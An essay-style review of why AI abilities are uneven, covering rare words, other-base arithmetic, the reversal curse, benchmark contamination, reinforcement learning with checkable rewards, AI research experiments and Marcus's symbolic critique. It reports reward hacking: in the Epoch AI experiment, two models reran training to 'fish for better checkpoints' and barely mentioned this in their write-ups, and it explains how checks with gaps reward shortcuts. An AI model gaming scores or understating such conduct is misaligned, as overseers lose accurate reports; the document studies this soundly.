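Rare words still cause errors in newer tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) examines whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when rare words replace common ones. On one set of passive sentences, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest, one of the largest drops in the study. On another set, it fell from 88.5% to 76.1%. But when a slightly different group of models was scored on the probabilities they gave to the sentences, accuracy on that second set rose from 86.0% to 88.6%. At least on that set,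 the rare words seem to have interfered more with answering the question than with the models' grasp of the grammar.

### Arithmetic in other bases

Ordinary arithmetic is in base 10, where a column carries when it reaches ten. In base 9, it carries at nine. To add 35 and 46 in base 9, we first add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82, where base 10 would give 81. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt the method.

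In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases. They also checked that it could count in each base by asking for the number that comes after a given one.

| Base | Immediate answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
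| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Working step by step lowered its score in base 8. This makes sense if it had memorised some of the sums, but would be odd if it had already been carrying digits when it answered without steps.

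The results with worked examples complicate this picture. One example raised GPT-4's base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But in bases 11 and 16, one example lowered the score, and even with sixteen GPT-4 did worse than in base 10.

Wu and colleagues also invented a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what a program would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. It judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy, but this fell to 53.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

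The researchers did not test people, who might also be slower or make more mistakes in base 9, but they suspect that people would succeed with enough time. They also found that GPT-4 usually did better on an altered task when it was good at the ordinary version, which suggests that some of its skill carried over. They conclude that a model can both reason and recite at once.

In a test from October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition, with numbers of up to ten digits, at least once, but left an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications unsolved. These figures don't isolate the effect of the base, because multiplication is also harder than addition and the limit on answer length probably cut some of the multiplications short.

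The smallest model could do three-digit base-7 addition, but not reliably. It got 8% of the sums right on its first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. Each sum has hundreds of possible answers, so blind guessing would rarely find the right one in 32 attempts.

Changing the meaning of a symbol can be much easier for models than working in base 9. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) reports that every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after seeing "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7". In Chang's account, a model follows the patterns it learned in training until the prompt supports another rule more strongly. But adding small numbers is extremely common in text, so the models only had to switch from one well-practised rule to another, whereas base 9 requires a rule that few texts demonstrate.

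### Facts learned in one direction

Training text can also state a fact often in one order and rarely in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent 33% of the time. An article about Tom Cruise may name his mother, but few texts start with his mother and then name him.

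To control what a model had read, "The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 further on invented facts that put a description before a person's name. The model could then supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but almost never the description from the name. Models could reverse such a fact when it was in the prompt rather than the training data.

The training objective allows this. For the text "A is B", the model's error is

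−log p(A) − log p(B | "A is").

Training lowers this error by raising the probability of B after "A is". The reverse question depends on p(A | "B is"), which doesn't appear in the formula, so the error can reach its minimum whatever that probability is. A language model calculates the probability of each word from the words before it, and nothing in training checks the calculations for the two directions against each other. Bayes' rule would connect them if the model looked up both in one table of how often A and B occur together. A printed telephone directory has the same limitation, because it is sorted by name and finding whose number you have means searching the whole book.

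Two papers from 2025 propose remedies. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues) found that models usually drew such inferences more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in further training. The researchers therefore had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, including reversals. Adding this text to the training data improved the results. *Latent Learning* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues) argues that training stores what helps with the present prediction and neglects what might be useful later. It proposes bringing the original document back into the prompt when it becomes relevant. The researchers chose the right document in their experiments, so a working system would still have to find it.

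The rates from 2023 are a poor guide to how current chatbots perform, because current chatbots can often search the web. A reasoning model could also list likely celebrities and check the parents of each one. Both methods work around the asymmetry, but it remains in what the network has learned.

### When the test is in the text

Data contamination is an extreme case of dense training text. Suppose a share c of a benchmark's questions was in the training data, and the model gets those right with probability m. If it gets new questions right with probability a, its score will be

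c × m + (1 − c) × a.

With c = 40%, m = 95% and a = 20%, the score is 0.38 + 0.12 = 50%, which is 2.5 times what the model would score on new questions.

Outsiders seldom know how much of a test was in a model's training data, but publication dates can provide evidence. GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training ended, which Mitchell, in The Yale Review, takes as a strong indication that the earlier ones were in its training data. The later problems might also have been harder, but that would explain the drop only if difficulty rose sharply around the time training ended.

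Wu and colleagues designed their altered tasks partly to avoid contamination, since a memorised base-10 sum is usually wrong in base 9. But they can't rule out that some of the altered tasks were in the training text. If so, the true performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is larger than they measured.

### Do larger models fail on rarer things?

If networks fail at tasks because the training text contains few examples of them, more training and larger networks should remove failures on common tasks first, leaving failures on increasingly rare ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by controlling how often a task appeared in training.

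The researchers trained versions of the open language model OLMo, with 4 million to 4 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with examples of an invented task. They put 100 arbitrary words in a hidden order, and each example named two of the words and showed which came first. Half of the possible pairs never appeared in training. The task's frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches.

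Larger models learned the task at lower frequencies in the training text than smaller ones did. They also did well on pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the order and not just a list of pairs. On a second invented task, modular addition, only the larger models generalised to new pairs, and only when the task appeared often in the training text.

A simplified mathematical model shows why size might help. Suppose a network has room for N features, where a feature is a piece of information that helps with some task. The network that minimises average error keeps the N features with the highest value of

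frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to that task.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one makes up 5%, and the features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by how often each task appears, the common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features will use them all for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one. With room for five, it will also learn the rare task's best feature, because the common task's fifth feature has a value of only 0.04.

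Huang and colleagues also found that a small network may start to learn a rare task and then lose it. Each example changes the weights a little, but training on common text overwrites the change before the next example arrives. In a larger network, more of the change survives. Consistent with this, OLMo models learned the invented task less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced clusters.

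The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3, and the researchers didn't test extremely rare tasks. The results support the prediction, but they don't show how rare a task must be before a leading model of late 2026 fails at it.

Developers can also fill a gap directly by adding examples of the task, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a program or another model, makes this easy for gaps developers have noticed, but it helps less with gaps nobody has thought of. Similarly, robot controllers trained with moved cameras still failed when the arm started in a new position.

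Frequency is not always a good predictor, however. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes models that learned to match biomedical terms with their official identifiers. Their success correlated strongly with how often an identifier appeared in the literature, but they memorised identifiers for gene functions better than gene symbols, which are far more common. The model for genes also matched pairs it had not seen in training, which only a different kind of frequency or some regularity in the material could explain. Gene symbols are often abbreviations of gene names, which may have given the model a pattern to learn.

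### Problems that nobody had solved

Language models have proved famous open conjectures, and no training text contained those proofs. This refutes the crude version of the explanation, that a model can do only what appears in its training text.

McCoy and colleagues claimed in 2023 only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that rare tasks are impossible. In 2024 they added that a full account has to consider every kind of training a model receives. Training in reasoning should make a model better at step-by-step tasks, but the effects of learning to predict text should still be visible.

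Another possible defence is that a new proof can consist of familiar steps. Mathematicians have published many lemmas and techniques, so the training text may cover every step well even if nobody has put the steps in that order. This is plausible, but at each point in a long proof there are many familiar steps to choose from, and most don't help. The frequency of the steps in the text doesn't explain how a model finds the few that work.

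The defence also risks making the explanation impossible to test. If every success is taken as evidence that the training text was dense enough, and every failure as evidence of a gap, no result could count against the explanation. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that measured or set how often tasks appeared in the text separately from the models' scores, as with the sorting orders in C4 and the invented tasks in OLMo's training text. These studies support the claim that frequency affects how easily and reliably a model performs a task.

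Outsiders can't count the examples in a commercial model's secret training data, but they can compare tasks that differ in little except how common they are. They could ask a leading model to decode messages whose letters have been shifted 12 or 13 places along the alphabet, using enough unlikely messages to bring its accuracy well below 100%. If the model did equally well on both shifts and needed the same amount of working, the explanation would have failed a fair test. In 2024, o1-preview still did better with 13, the more common shift.

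## Why does ability grow fastest where answers can be checked?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers give it huge numbers of problems, have a program check its answers, and strengthen whatever led to the right ones. This later stage of training accounts for much of the recent improvement in language models. A third explanation for uneven ability is that this stage requires answers a program can check. A program can mark a sum or test software, but it can't tell whether a research question is worth a year's work. If this explanation is right, skill should grow fastest in mathematics and programming and spread unevenly beyond them.

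### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, say eight. The attempts differ because it draws each word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
2. A program checks each attempt. It may compare the final number with a known answer, run the model's code on a set of tests, or use a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is logically valid. A right attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
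3. The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each attempt's own reward.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the words of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.
5. The process starts again with another problem.

If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average, the change in the weights is proportional to the sum over all attempts of

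(rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt i),

where ∇ log p(attempt i) is the direction in which the weights have to move to make that attempt more likely. With two right attempts out of eight, r̄ is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model therefore needs some skill to begin with. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 8%. As the model improves, it starts to solve harder problems. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, so it can find methods that no person has used.

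The model learns to pass the check, even if the check has gaps. Suppose it has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and every test list contains only positive numbers. A program that starts from 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number will pass all the tests, so training rewards this shortcut as fully as a correct program. But given the list −5, −2, −9, it will answer 0 instead of −2.

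### Karpathy's and Sutskever's accounts

Karpathy, who popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence", argues that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. Willison (2025) quotes his three conditions for practising a task: it must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt. Chess meets all three. Choosing a direction for a laboratory meets none of them well, because each attempt takes months or years and luck affects the outcome.

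Karpathy thinks this is why the frontier of model ability is jagged. Models may overtake the best experts at mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer. They lag at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense. Developers have to rely on imitation for those tasks, or hope that skill carries over from the checkable ones.

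But many of the failures described in earlier sections are easy to check. A program can mark a decoded cipher, a sum in base 9 or a choice between walking and driving to the car wash. Checkable answers make training possible, but someone still has to decide to train the model on the task. Karpathy has since added this to his account. A summary of a 2026 interview with him, reposted by MarketNews, lists two factors, verifiability and "training attention". This version fits the failures better, but it is harder to test because outsiders rarely know what a company has trained its models on.

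Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence, has suggested that developers design training tasks with the tests in mind. He gave this as one explanation of why models do so well on tests yet disappoint in use, in the interview covered by *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). According to Wegner, he called the human researchers "the real reward hackers", comparing them to models that earn their reward without doing what the designers intended.

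Sutskever also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought that current models resemble the first. If anything, the models are more extreme, since developers can also train them on variations of every contest problem ever set.

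The second student's result is better evidence of general talent because it took so little practice, though the analogy doesn't imply that practice harmed the first student. Similarly, a model's contest score may accurately measure its skill at contests and still be weak evidence of its ability at other programming work.

### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far the skill spreads by comparing more than 20 open models that developers had trained further for reasoning. They divided each model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. If a model's mathematics score rises from 50 to 75, a gain of 50%, and its science score rises from 40 to 44, a gain of 10%, the result is 0.2, meaning a fifth of the improvement carried over. A negative result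 means the model got worse outside mathematics.

Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little at other tasks. But their developers had used different data and methods, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, only on mathematics. One learned by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version also improved at other kinds of task, while the imitation version often got worse at things the model could already do.

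The researchers found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens attempts the model wrote itself, so it can improve without moving far from what it already does, whereas imitation trains it to produce text it would not have written.

These results count against the simplest version of the third explanation. Practice on checkable problems also improves a model's ability on other problems, and does so more than practice by imitation, but the benefit varies by area. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. The model readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on the other areas, but it improved substantially at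 logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when it practised them directly.

All six areas had automatic checks, so checkability can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, while the other three areas are rarer. Practice may therefore bring out skills that models began to learn from that text, which would connect this explanation with the one about gaps in the text. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and neither tested open-ended work that takes days.

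### Mathematics

Mathematics meets Karpathy's conditions better than almost any other subject, but AI's progress on open problems still looked modest in early 2026. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been very good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". He said that about fifty had been solved with AI assistance and about six hundred remained.

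By December, the harder problems were being solved too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

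Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. AI therefore showed no special tendency to find counterexamples, even though a program can sometimes find one by trying a great many numbers. One number without a certain property is enough to refute the claim that all numbers of its kind have it, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

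This success also suggests that rewarding only the final answer can build a good deal of judgement, at least where a model can train on many problems with known answers. A program can check a finished proof, but finding one requires choosing an approach, deciding which intermediate results to aim for and abandoning hopeless ideas. No program scores those choices separately, yet models have become good enough at them to settle famous conjectures.

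The count shows which problems models solved, but not how many similar or easier ones the same models failed, so it doesn't measure how reliable a model is on neighbouring problems.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems, but describes solving them as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proof checker Lean, for instance, accepts an obscure proof as readily as one that explains why a theorem is true, so practice against it doesn't reward a model for finding the explanatory proof. The statement is about the purpose of mathematics, so it isn't evidence that the models fail to understand their own proofs.

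### Research on AI itself

AI research combines work that a program can score, such as making code run faster, with decisions that nobody can score quickly. The evaluation group METR tests models on both. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

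That growth rate is evidence of how much reinforcement learning has contributed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computation developers could afford. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast still has a year to run.

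METR's results were more mixed on tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar".

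Companies' records of everyday work show a different kind of unevenness. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, finish researchers' assignments without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

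The order of these two results is roughly the opposite of what checkability alone would predict. Tests can show whether such code works and how fast it runs, while monitoring a training run can require noticing that something looks odd, which is harder to score. Perhaps much of the monitoring is routine, while the code has to fit into a large private system that no public training text describes. The estimates don't separate these possibilities.

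Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the remaining 75% of the coding tasks as failures, but some of them may have succeeded after a person stepped in. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

The coding agents are getting better at longer assignments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the share completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The agents may plan badly, but a plan also takes few words, and researchers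 may prefer to set the direction themselves.

Agents handle much shorter tasks at work than their test results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's measure. The estimates were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The estimates were extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is very large. A test question normally comes with a clear definition of success and everything needed to answer it, whereas an assignment at work may depend on facts that only a colleague knows.

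### Two attempts at a whole research project

Two experiments in 2026 asked agents to do a complete piece of AI research, from the idea to the write-up.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, the researchers used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

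On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning shows they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

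The project gave the models an automatic score showing whether a method worked, but it did not meet Karpathy's condition of efficiency because each attempt required a costly training run. A developer can give a model millions of mathematics problems to practise on, but not millions of projects like this. One would also expect repeated runs from a system trained to raise a score by any means that works, and Owen and Bye think these runs were probably reward hacking.

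Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper and showed signs of having memorized its details, but neither matched the result. Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of the human one. The experiment covers only one human method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

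The other experiment had no automatic score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got the main questions of two unpublished papers from their writers, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer those questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped these ideas based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews included many of the objections the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing new work. Both runs ended with hours to spare and more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

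These look like failures of judgement, as the third explanation would predict. But the agents also ignored explicit length limits for their papers, which any word counter could check. Some failures may come from the harness, which must track time, money and earlier decisions over a long project. The change of harness on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the harness can matter. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and judged only two cases.

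### Is the gap growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all worked on that experiment, conclude more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will largely determine how fast AI changes the world.

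There is strong evidence of a gap between models' ability on checkable tasks and on hard-to-check ones, but much weaker evidence that it is growing, because nobody has measured both kinds of task on one scale. METR reports results on checkable tasks in hours, and results on test design as a judgement of whether a model is above or below a standard. If a model goes from 1 hour to 27 on the first scale and from "clearly below" to "borderline above" on the second, we can't tell which change is larger. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

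Weaknesses on open-ended tasks might also matter less than the word "chasm" suggests, if they don't slow the work as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't fully assess these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

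Kirgis and colleagues leave open whether AI research will run into further bottlenecks. If many remain, they argue, even a very large speed-up in part of the work would do little for the whole. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Speeding up half of the work a hundredfold gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Speeding up 90% of it a hundredfold gives about 9. A doubling like the one at Anthropic is therefore possible even if AI has barely touched half of the work. It is equally possible if AI has made a modest difference to all of it, including the parts that require judgement. In the first case, progress would soon run into the tasks that no program can score, and in the second it might not.

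## Do neural networks lack something that human minds have?

If unsuitable training caused all the failures, better training could in principle remove them. A fourth explanation is that networks lack something people have, though its supporters disagree about what. Gary Marcus thinks they need a way to represent variables. Melanie Mitchell emphasises bodies, drives and active engagement with the world. Others suggest that networks monitor their own thinking poorly, or that they lack abilities that barely show up in tests or training data. Any of these differences might also help to explain why people learn language from far fewer examples than networks do.

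### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small networks to copy a row of ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 possible rows learned the task. He trained another only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and it failed on odd numbers, which end in 1. Given a row of 1s, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. He informally asked adults about a shorter version, and they copied the whole row.

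The network's answer fits its training data, in which the last digit was always 0. To see why it doesn't apply what it learned about the other digits, take a simpler network in which every input digit connects directly to every output digit. Back-propagation, the usual method of working out how to adjust the weights, changes each one by

learning rate × error signal × activity of the input unit,

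where the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output).

Suppose the last output is 0.6 when it should be 0. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from an input digit of 1 falls by 0.072. The weight from the last input digit doesn't change, because that digit is 0 in every training example. Training therefore pushes the last output towards 0, but the network learns nothing about how to treat a 1 in the last place. What it learns about the other digits doesn't carry over, because each output's weights depend only on that output's error. Marcus found that adding units or layers between input and output made no difference.

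He defined the training space as all inputs made up of feature values that occurred in training. An unseen even number is inside this space because each of its digits has appeared in that place before, while every odd number is outside. He argued that networks of this kind often generalise well inside the space but can't extend a rule like copying beyond it.

More examples of the same kind don't help. Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", with a separate unit for each word. It couldn't complete "a blicket is a", and he argued that a network trained on 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Practice on another task didn't help either. A network learned to copy all the rows and then to reverse the even ones, but it still couldn't reverse the odd ones. People, by contrast, readily turn S O C into C O S after seeing W X H become H X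 W and H K X become X K H.

A system that stores the rule as f(x) = x doesn't have this problem, because x can stand for anything. Some networks can do this. For example, a network with one input unit connected to one output unit by a weight of 1 copies any number it receives. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, counts such a network as an implementation of a symbolic rule. He objects to networks that are supposed to make variables unnecessary.

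### What happened to the prediction

Some later failures look much like the one with odd numbers. For example, Lake and Baroni's 2023 network couldn't reliably repeat something four times when its training had left out results of that length. In his undated essay *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus extends the argument to what he calls outliers. He cites a crash involving an overturned double trailer, which the car's system had apparently not been trained on, whereas a person needs only the rule that one shouldn't drive into big things.

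The 1998 argument doesn't apply directly to language models. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in its input, so what it learns about copying a symbol in one position can work in another. Language models also break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so "blicket" is not entirely new to them. Marcus had considered remedies like the second, and replied that some new inputs will always contain an untrained feature, and that if a clever way of presenting the input makes a network succeed, whoever chose that presentation deserves the credit.

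His broader predictions have been less accurate. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that generative AI works for pattern recognition but not for the kind of formal reasoning needed in chess. Yet by September 2026, language models could solve major open problems in mathematics, as Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists acknowledged.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* compares remedies such as written-out reasoning to the adjustments in Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, so he needed an extra assumption to explain why Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun. In Copernicus's system, this follows from the arrangement of the planets. Similarly, the paper argues, training can make a network systematic, but nothing in the network's design requires it. The paper said its analysis predicts networks'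 persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles, yet in 2026 the winning competition entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. This result doesn't refute the paper's argument about what would explain systematic behaviour, but the paper was wrong to expect the failures to last.

Marcus is now more concerned with whether success in mathematics will carry over to other subjects. When OpenAI released its results on 372 problems, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or just a clever use of the proof checker Lean and artificial training data. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about its method or failure rate to tell. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more optimistic about the ideas themselves. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do "all sorts of new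 things" with them.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that Lean can check. Marcus doubts that such resources would help much in biology, business or robotics. He may be right, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that networks can't do formal reasoning.

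### Do symbolic tools explain the gains?

Marcus has long favoured neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules or programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scale. His evidence was a leaked file of 3,167 lines containing 486 branch points, where fixed rules determine what the program does next.

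The file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional software, but not how much that software improves its results. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the software. Every language model runs inside some ordinary software, so a broad enough definition of "neurosymbolic" would cover all of them.

Experiments that did vary the tools give mixed results. Running code let GPT-4 solve puzzles in scrambled alphabets about as well as humans. Python greatly helped o3 with ConceptARC puzzles shown as pictures. But when the puzzles were given as numbers, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored slightly lower with Python. A tool seems to help most when it does something the model does badly, such as counting positions or measuring an image.

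The PotARCin study better supports Marcus's view, because on some puzzles the programs GPT-5.4 wrote were more reliable than the model applying the same rules itself. Once the model has found a rule, it can be safer to run that rule as a program.

A model can also solve hard maths problems without using a symbolic tool. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, some AI entrants in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their answers in Lean, and the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five problems. But Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes an experimental OpenAI model that earned a gold-medal score without any external aids. A symbolic checker may still have scored that model's answers during training.

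In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger ran the reverse experiment by removing the network. They built AlexNot, which solves ARC puzzles with symbols alone. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, keeping and varying the better candidates. Hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and cost $0.000035 per task.

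The network that won the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the hidden tasks. When Case and Danger combined it with AlexNot, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the difference is only a rough guide to what AlexNot added. Still, AlexNot, which is cheap to run and contains no neural network, can solve some puzzles designed to test the learning of new rules. It remains far behind the best systems of 2026, including Frieder's entry, in which language models wrote and tested the programs. Case and Danger don't want a return to purely symbolic AI.

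### Networks that make their own symbols

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are a harder case, because the model devised them itself. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus lists what a system needs to extend rules freely. It must keep variables separate from their values, assign values to variables, represent relations between variables, apply operations to any value, and learn the relations from examples. Astra's notes appear to meet most of these conditions. They recorded quantities such as the position of a rotating hub, and Astra worked out from play how the controls changed those quantities.

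The symbolic view makes two claims. The first is that a system needs variables to extend a rule to any case. Astra's success supports this, since explicit variables accompanied it. The second is that designers have to build in the machinery for handling variables. In 1998, Marcus wrote that back-propagation "can never bootstrap its way into detecting correlations between variables". If Astra is a transformer trained in the usual way, as earlier GPT models were, its notes count against this second claim.

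They don't refute it completely, because Astra had presumably learned to use symbols from huge amounts of algebra and computer code that people had written. The shared weights of a transformer are also a kind of built-in structure that Marcus's networks lacked.

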